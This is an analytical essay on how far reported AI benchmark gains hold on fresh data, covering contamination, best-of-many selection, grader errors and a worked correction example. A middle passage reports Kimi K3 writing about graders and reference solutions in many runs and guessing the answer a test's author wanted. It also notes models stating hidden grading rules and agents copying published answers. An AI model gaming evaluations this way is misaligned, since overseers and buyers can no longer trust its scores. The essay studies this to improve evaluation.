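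DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within five points of Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics tests, but both models scored above 90% on most of them, which left little room for a difference. It trailed by 16 or 17 points on two non-public tests, CAISI's own PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2. It also trailed by 14 points on a public set of hacking challenges, so its poor results were not limited to non-public tests. It may simply be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. A developer can hide such weaknesses by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if none of them are contaminated.

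PortBench asks an agent to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Combining CAISI's figures with those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a comparison with SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public), % | PortBench (non-public), % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
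| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI objected that GLM-5.2 did much worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. That result is a good reason to reject Z.ai's claim, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2's public score is inflated. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both the public test and PortBench. A line fitted in log-odds to the five American models predicts 53% for GLM-5.2 on PortBench, about 12 points too high, but it is also 12 points too high for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16 too low for GPT-5.5.

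The most striking reversal in the table is between the two American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 leads by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails by 17.3 on PortBench, a deficit of more than three standard errors. Opus 4.8 may be better at fixing bugs and worse at translating programs, or leaks and faulty graders in SWE-bench Verified may have favoured it. Either way, the six-point lead is not a reason to choose Opus 4.8 for translating programs.

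### Two versions of FrontierCode

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether an agent's code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Maintainers write the tasks and a list of criteria for each. An agent earns a weighted share of the points but gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. The main score in version 1.1 covers 100 tasks, with five attempts at each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

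Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October 2026. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Every model's score fell, as Cognition intended, so the drops alone reveal nothing about inflation. What can be informative is how the models moved relative to each other. The predictions below come from a line in log-odds fitted to every model except SWE-2, a coding model:

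| Model | Version 1.1, % | Version 2.0, % | Predicted on 2.0, % | Residual, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 46.4 | −0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 42.4 | +0.4 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 32.8 | −8.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 26.5 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 25.1 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 19.1 | −1.4 |
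| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 18.5 | +0.8 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. Opus 5.5's lead over SWE-2 grew from 4.6 to 21.6 points, so treating them as near equals based on version 1.1 would have been badly wrong for the harder work. Among the other models, every lead grew except Kimi K3's 0.3-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reversed. If the leading models had been the most heavily tuned to version 1.1, one would expect their leads to shrink.

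The exception is SWE-2, which came third on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. Its version 2.0 score is nine points below the line that predicts it from version 1.1, while the other seven models are all within about two points of the line. SWE-2 could have been tuned to version 1.1's tasks, or it could be good at writing small changes but struggle with large ones. Luck could also explain the gap. Around SWE-2's score, one extra point on version 1.1 raises the prediction for version 2.0 by almost three, so about three points of luck on the first hundred tasks would be enough to account for all nine.

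Kimi K3 lost 26.5 points, slightly more than SWE-2 did, but that is about the drop expected from its version 1.1 score.

### Kimi K3 outside its coding benchmarks

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it did real work. K3's coding scores were similar to those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos, but LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's own biology benchmarks.

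A developer is less likely to have tuned a model to these biology tests than to famous coding ones, but a model can also be excellent at programming and mediocre at biology. LatchBio's transcripts are more revealing. K3 referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models. Even in a set of tasks from which LatchBio had removed every mention of grading, K3 wrote about being evaluated in 29% of runs. In some biology runs, it guessed which answer the test's author wanted and then looked for a method that would produce it.

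LatchBio counted these references by searching for keywords, and some of its search terms, such as "synthetic data" and "required fields", can also occur in ordinary work. The method also misses cases where a model thinks about graders without writing it down. Still, the result fits the later finding that K3.1 Pro stated Terminal-Bench's hidden grading rules as instructions. LatchBio found that runs with such references tended to score lower, so the habit does not seem to have helped on these tests. If it does raise scores on benchmarks with predictable graders, those gains would probably not carry over to ungraded work.

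*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20. K3 did beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. These results weaken the case that K3 is a frontier model in general, but they cover only cybersecurity and provide little evidence about whether its coding gains would hold on fresh coding tasks.

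### Gains on work with no published answer

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, which have no short answer key to leak, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Recitation can't plausibly explain a rise of almost 39 points. A developer could still practise on similar projects or choose a harness that suits such work, so the size of the gain is less certain than its existence. The result supports the claim that agents have become much better at complete pieces of paid work.

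*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 of the final answers right. Its true success rate on similar problems is probably above 89%. It can't have memorised unpublished solutions, and in several cases it was right where the human solution was wrong. This is strong evidence that the model is highly skilled at well-defined calculations, but measuring a gain would also require an older model's score on the same problems.

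Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof could not have leaked into the model's training data, because none existed before. The result therefore shows that a current model, guided by an expert, can produce new mathematics. But evaluators can't calculate a success rate from one success, or use it to determine whether a five-point gain on a mathematics benchmark will hold.

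### Checking repeated tries

A capable model can still sometimes fail easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), using 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when each had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

Single-try and repeated-try scores can differ a lot. If a model has an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, it scores 97% on one try but answers only 86% of the questions correctly five times in a row. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions scores 97% on both measures. An evaluator comparing two models should calculate the gain on both measures, giving each model the same number of tries. If the newer model leads on single tries but not on repeated ones, its advantage may be of little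 use for work that has to succeed every time.

Repeating identical questions can't expose contamination, since a memorised answer may be perfectly consistent, so this check doesn't replace altered questions.

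## Turning the signs into a discount

An evaluator who can run both models on a fresh set can measure how much of a gain holds. Without a fresh set, they have to estimate it from the signs that the other checks turn up. This table ranks those signs, starting with the one that has the best evidence of going with shrinkage:

| Rank | Sign | What the check needs | Cause | Link with shrinkage | Evidence |
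|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few questions, or the best of many attempts | Number of questions and attempts | Luck and test reuse | Winner's score 2.4 points too high on half-size tests, almost no effect on very large ones | One direct test on 14 benchmarks, several older studies |
| 2 | Agents copy published answers | Transcripts, and reruns with access blocked | Copying | Leads kept 40%, 87% and 153% | Three studies of scores, one of leads |
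| 3 | Score falls at the training cutoff | Dated questions and a control | Contamination | Clear on contest problems, weak or absent on software tasks | Five studies, mixed results |
| 4 | Stronger tests reject old passes | A better grader | Weak grader | Leader lost 16.6 points and four places | Two studies, both on old tasks |
| 5 | Model recites test questions | Model output, ideally from a base model | Contamination | Gains mostly vanished on a newer contest | One model family |
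| 6 | Score falls on altered questions | Edited questions and a control | Contamination, habit or added difficulty | Drops of up to 16 points on software tasks | Three studies of scores, none checked against a fresh set |
| 7 | Test text is unusually predictable | Token probabilities | Contamination | Rank correlation of about 0.36 | One study, correlation only |
| 8 | Gain is missing from similar benchmarks | Published scores | Tuning, practice or specialisation | Unknown | No study |
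| 9 | Model often cheats on other tasks | A separate cheating test | Shortcuts | Unknown | No study |

Recitation is the best proof that a model has seen a test, but it ranks only fifth because seeing a test can add twenty points to a score or none. Most of the studies measured how far one model's score fell, and few compared two models, so there is little direct evidence about how much of a gain holds on fresh data. The published cases are probably also a biased sample, since researchers tend to investigate benchmarks and models they already suspect. An ordinary gain may therefore shrink less than the well-known cases suggest.

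### Correcting for one cause at a time

The first step is to add the sampling error that launch announcements usually leave out. This doesn't change the reported gain, but it shows whether the later corrections are worth making. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 60 improvements reported in papers on benchmarks graded by a language model. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5, smaller than every measurement-error floor the paper calculated. Only one benchmark appeared often enough for a direct comparison, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure.

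The second step is to subtract the bias that comes from reporting only the best of several variants. The top score on a public leaderboard has a similar bias, because it is the best of many entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this bias in *SOTA or Luck?*. They draw a smaller set of tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and rank all the models again. The top model on this draw usually scores higher than it does on the whole benchmark. They repeat the draw thousands of times, average the excess and scale it down to match the size of the full benchmark.

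For SWE-bench Verified, each draw has 268 tasks, and the correction is 0.9 points for the two entries tied at 79.2%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. On the full benchmarks, the corrections range from 0.1 to 3.9 points, and the two largest are for tests with only 50 tasks. Another approach, called selective inference, calculates a range for a model's true score that accounts for the model being the winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboards as one application. Neither approach corrects for contamination.

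The third step is to rescore both models without the contaminated questions, dividing the number of correct answers by the number of questions that remain. The no-credit score, which counts every contaminated question as wrong, is a lower bound.

The fourth step is to correct for grader errors. With a for the false-pass rate and b for the false-fail rate, the earlier grader formula gives a true accuracy of

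$$t = \frac{\text{score} - a}{1-a-b}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction when the grader is a language model. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below a/(a + b) and too low when it is above, so the correction can lower or raise it. The correction also magnifies chance errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a proof that the variance grows with 1/(1 − a − b)², so correcting for a grader with a = b = 25% doubles the standard error.

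Even careful graders make enough mistakes to matter. *Veritas* (2026) examined MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tasks graded by a language model. The grader changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it marked identical answers twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. DeepSWE's hand-written tests gave full marks to at least one deliberately incomplete patch on 36 of 106 tasks. But models may rarely submit such patches, so an evaluator has to estimate a and b from each model's own answers. The evaluator can skip this step if the aim is to predict a fresh score from the same faulty grader.

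### Shrinking what is left

The remaining gain may still shrink for reasons nobody has found. The best guide to how much is what happened to comparable gains, and **empirical Bayes shrinkage** is the statistical method for using those past cases. It moves a new estimate towards the pattern in earlier ones, and moves it further when the new estimate is noisier.

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, did this for medicine, using 23,747 clinical trials. When a trial's result only just reached the usual 5% significance threshold, the reported effect was typically 1.7 times the true one. That factor doesn't carry over to benchmarks, but the same kind of exaggeration can occur there. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove that it gets worse as a study's chance of detecting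 a real effect falls. A 100-question benchmark has very little chance of detecting a three-point gain.

For benchmark gains, let g be the gain left after the first four steps and r the average gain retention in comparable replications. The predicted gain on fresh data is then r × g. If the evaluator can also afford a small fresh set, on which the gain is f, the two estimates combine as

$$\hat G = w f + (1-w)\,r g, \qquad w = \frac{s_P^2}{s_P^2 + s_f^2}, \qquad s_P^2 \approx r^2 s_g^2 + g^2 s_r^2$$

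Here s_f and s_g are the standard errors of f and g, s_r is how much retention varies between cases, and s_P is the resulting uncertainty in the prediction. The more precise estimate gets more weight. With no fresh questions, w is zero and the estimate is r × g.

Three replications used questions that were unlikely to have entered the training data with their answers. Retention was 1.01 for ImageNet after the correction for noisy votes, 0.92 for SQuAD and 0.87 for CIFAR-10 in log-odds, for an average of 0.93. This is thin evidence from older models. *Scientist World* (2026) adds recent evidence from AI agents that did research, using one score to improve their methods before a final evaluation on hidden data. A gain on the first score became a loss on the hidden data in 8% of runs that improved an existing method and 5% of runs that designed a new one. A gain can shrink a lot without reversing,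 but these results make it hard to justify a heavy discount without a specific reason.

### Counting the same cause twice

The right value of r depends on which corrections have already been made. GSM1k retentions, for example, already include the effect of contamination, so an evaluator who removes contaminated questions and then multiplies by a GSM1k retention subtracts that effect twice. The evaluator can instead apply the GSM1k retention to the reported gain, or apply a retention from uncontaminated replications to the corrected gain.

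It is also easy to count luck twice. Suppose ten developers each test five variants, all equally good, and report only their best score. If the errors are independent, the best of five is too high by 1.16 standard errors on average, and the best of ten by 1.54. Adding the two gives 2.70, which overstates the bias, because the top score on the leaderboard is the best of 50 variants and its expected bias is 2.25 standard errors.

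Different checks can flag the same question. If a model recites a question and also fails an altered version, the evaluator should remove that question but not also subtract the drop on the altered set.

### An eight-point gain, worked through

In this hypothetical example, a developer reports that its new model scores 78% on a 500-question benchmark and its old model 70%. The developer chose the new model from five variants based on their scores on this benchmark, but tested only one version of the old model. An audit finds 50 of the questions (10%) in the new model's training data and none in the old model's.

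| Step | Assumed input | Gain left, points | Range from this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the sampling error | Wang's rule for paired comparisons | 8.0 | 4.2 to 11.8 |
| Subtract the best-of-five bias | Correlation of 0.8 between variants' scores | 7.0 | 6.5 to 7.5 |
| Remove the contaminated questions | New model got 48 of the 50 right, old model 35 | 5.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 |
| Correct for grader errors | Grader passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, for both models | 5.9 | 4.0 to 7.9 |
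| Multiply by past retention | 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.25 | 5.5 | 2.6 to 8.4 |

The new model's score has a standard error of 1.85 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between variants, picking the best of five inflates the score by 1.16 × 1.85 × √(1 − 0.8), or about one point. The inflation would be 1.5 points if the correlation were 0.5, and perhaps half a point if the variants really differed in skill.

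On the 450 clean questions, the new model got 342 right (76%) and the old one 315 (70%). That is a six-point gain, so contamination accounts for two of the original eight points. The range allows a point either way for questions that the audit missed or flagged by mistake. Giving the new model no credit for the 50 flagged questions lowers its score to 342 out of 500, or 68.4%, which would put it 1.6 points behind the old one. That floor is too low, because a model that solved 76% of the clean questions would probably have solved many of the flagged ones without contamination.

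After these two steps, the scores are 75% and 70%. The grader correction raises them to 82.4% and 76.5%, so the gain grows from 5 points to 5.9. The share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong is worth measuring carefully, because small errors in it change the result. If that share were 8% for the new model instead of 10%, the gain would be 4.0 points, and at 12% it would be 7.9.

The standard deviation of 0.25 for retention is a judgement. Retention varied less than this in the three replications, but they mostly covered wide leads, and a shift of a few points changes retention more when the lead is narrow.

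If these uncertainties are independent, the predicted gain on fresh data is about 5.5 points, with a 95% range from −0.3 to 11.2. The discount is about 2.5 points, almost a third of the reported gain. The new model has about a 97% chance of being better, but its lead could be one point or ten. Sampling error adds more to the width of the range than all the other uncertainties combined, so using more questions would narrow it most.

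Suppose the evaluator then pays for 300 fresh questions with carefully checked answers, and the new model leads by three points on them. This lead has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the prediction, so w is 0.57. The combined estimate is 4.1 points, with a range of 0.3 to 7.9.

### A gain that needs no discount

Two image classifiers tested by Recht and colleagues had a gap of about the same size. On the original ImageNet images, an older network called VGG-19 scored 74.2% and a newer one called NASNet scored 82.5%, a gain of 8.3 points. With 50,000 images, the sampling error is about 0.4 points either way at 95% confidence. Even if NASNet had been the best of 200 similar variants, the selection bias would have been about 0.2 points. The training images were known and kept separate from the test images, and both models were scored against the same labels. There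 is therefore almost nothing to subtract in the first four steps.

On the fresh images, the scores were 61.9% and 72.2%, so the gain grew to 10.3 points. The harder images left more room for a difference, and in log-odds the retention was 0.95. An evaluator who discounted the original gain by almost a third out of habit would have predicted a gain of 5.7 points.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found a similar pattern in simulated business experiments that pick the best of several options. The uncorrected estimate worked best when the options differed a lot, but when they were nearly equal, choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring it with another worked better. A correction also adds noise, which can make it harder to tell whether the winner is worth adopting.

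### Is a numerical discount false precision?

The estimate of 5.5 points is arguably too precise. The correlation between variants, the grader's error rates and the retention are all partly guesses, and another evaluator could reasonably arrive at four points or seven. Past cases may also be a poor guide to a new one. Van Zwet and colleagues expect statisticians of different schools to object to treating a new trial as interchangeable with thousands of old ones. The problem is worse for benchmarks, where the retention of 0.93 comes from three replications instead of 23,747 trials.

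But repeating the developer's figure amounts to applying a discount of zero without defending it. Van Zwet and colleagues reply that the average of past cases is still useful for calibration. Someone with good reason to be more optimistic than usual about a result can treat the average as a lower bound, and a pessimist can treat it as an upper bound. Writing down each input also lets critics replace any they disagree with.

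An evaluator can also test a discount by recording a prediction before a fresh set exists and comparing it with the result. Another check, from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is to compare two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the full procedure finds a clear gain between them, something in the procedure is wrong.

The reply justifies giving a range, but not a midpoint with a decimal. Only the correction for leaderboard luck has passed a test on held-out questions, and Xu and colleagues warn that it can overcorrect when the differences between models are about as large as the noise. Nobody seems to have tested all five steps together. A fair summary of the worked example is "probably five or six points, but possibly as few as zero or as many as eleven."

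### Rules that reduce the guesswork

A developer or benchmark maker could replace several of the assumed inputs with facts. Evaluation bodies have begun to write rules, most of them voluntary, for supplying these facts.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes withholding part of every benchmark. The withheld part has to be large because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material, but evaluators still disagree about how large. In July 2026, NIST described a new programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and password-protecting public test files.

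**Disclosure.** The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who adjust their prompts or grading rules to document what they changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results. The same record from a developer would give the number of variants for the second step. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for routine reports on how developers removed test questions from training data, which would help with the third step. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the model's developer.

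ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. When two models are compared, Miller recommends also publishing the paired difference between their scores, its standard error, and the correlation between the scores.

NIST's draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers similar topics and is also voluntary. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have stricter obligations. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires their evaluations to be reproducible and to show that results hold outside the test conditions.

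**Retirement.** *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a three-phase process of assessing a benchmark, reporting its problems and notifying its users. The benchmark can be repaired or withdrawn completely. Governments or industry groups could run this process for benchmarks their makers have abandoned, and could publish lists of retired ones. A replacement needs the same scrutiny, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

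### Who loses when the discount is wrong

A buyer who discounts too little may pay extra for a model that is hardly better, or needlessly rebuild a product around it. Discounting too much means missing a useful improvement, but the buyer can usually correct that mistake later. If two models cost the same and switching is free, the size of the discount hardly matters, because the buyer should choose whichever is more likely to be better.

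For a safety evaluator checking whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, the greater danger is discounting too much. They could dismiss a real capability as contamination and allow the model to be released without safeguards. The evaluator should still subtract gains from luck on the test, since luck is of no use to an attacker. But a model that has memorised dangerous instructions may still be able to give them to a user, so the evaluator shouldn't subtract that knowledge just because it came from training data. Graders that reject correct answers can also hide a dangerous ability.

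According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires companies to test with at least state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities, so that they don't underestimate it. Exaggerating a model's dangers is also harmful, because it can delay useful models and divert attention from other risks.

Both kinds of user can start from the same range and choose different points in it. If each point of overestimation costs c_over and each point of underestimation costs c_under, the figure with the lowest expected cost is the one that the true gain falls below with probability

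$$q = \frac{c_{under}}{c_{under}+c_{over}}$$

Suppose a buyer loses three times as much from each point of overestimation as from each point of underestimation. Then q is 25%, and in the worked example the buyer should plan on a gain of about 3.5 points. For a safety evaluator, if each point of underestimation is nine times as bad as each point of overestimation, q is 90%. The evaluator should prepare for a gain of 9.2 points, which is more than the developer reported.
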